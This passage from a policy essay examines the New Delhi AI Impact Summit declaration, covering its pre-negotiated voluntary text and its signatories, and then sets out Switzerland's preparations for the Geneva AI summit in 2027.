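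Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* reported that Indian government bodies were involved in organising about 40 per cent of the summit's sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. Chief executives had their own roundtable, but trade unions and human rights groups had no forum of similar standing.

Like its predecessors, the AI Impact Summit declaration was almost entirely settled before the summit opened. Officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft six days beforehand (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The official version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) differs from it only in small corrections of language, such as "complementarity" for "complimentarily". The summit's half a million visitors therefore had no more influence on the wording than the audience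 at the Grand Palais had in Paris.

India nevertheless published the declaration late on Saturday 21 February, a day after it was expected, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. Since the wording hardly changed, the organisers were probably waiting for more governments to endorse it. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it at first. The ministry's list later grew to 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States, Britain, China and Russia are all on it.

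This time the text was close to the minimum that every signatory could accept. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the signatories "take note" of something six times. They make no concrete commitments. In the passage on security, they support "industry-led voluntary measures" but don't mention misuse or loss of control.

The declaration also leaves out the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and any mention of the United Nations, which were among the things American officials reportedly disliked in Paris. It still endorses international co-operation and energy-efficient AI. The Brussels draft was already a revision, so an earlier version may have had the missing words, and India may have had its own reasons for leaving them out. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes the American signature as part of a shift towards voluntary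 safety measures.

New Delhi is the best evidence for Galissaire's argument, since the summit was larger than Paris and produced a weaker text with more signatories. But the differences from Paris look more like concessions to the United States than the result of adding thirty smaller governments, and the United States would have had at least as much influence in a group of eleven.

Inviting more people did little to spread influence more widely either. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* credits India with new openings for civil society and researchers from poorer countries, but finds that groups outside government and business still had little power over agendas and outcomes.

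### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a "Road to Geneva" beforehand, a series of events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The summit will run alongside the UN's AI for Good summit and a conference called PAIRS, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The official programme will therefore be closer in length to Bletchley's, and other organisers will run the wider gatherings around it.

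Some of the consultation for the Geneva summit took place early enough to be useful. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 and an open call for written submissions. The roundtable's organisers sent a report on both to the Swiss government more than a year before the summit.

In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would not influence the agenda or the political results. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, to lead the preparations. It wants partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches" that last beyond the summit. The announcement does not mention a declaration or a separate track for frontier AI.

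Switzerland, as host, also has national interests. Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, said in September that the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Macron had promoted France in much the same way at the Grand Palais.

Switzerland, unlike France, could hold a smaller negotiation without excluding countries outside the older initiatives from the subject altogether, because those countries can now also be heard at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments in Paris could only promise the Dialogue, but its first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. Rösti told that meeting that he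 wanted the participation of developing countries to be one of the themes in 2027.
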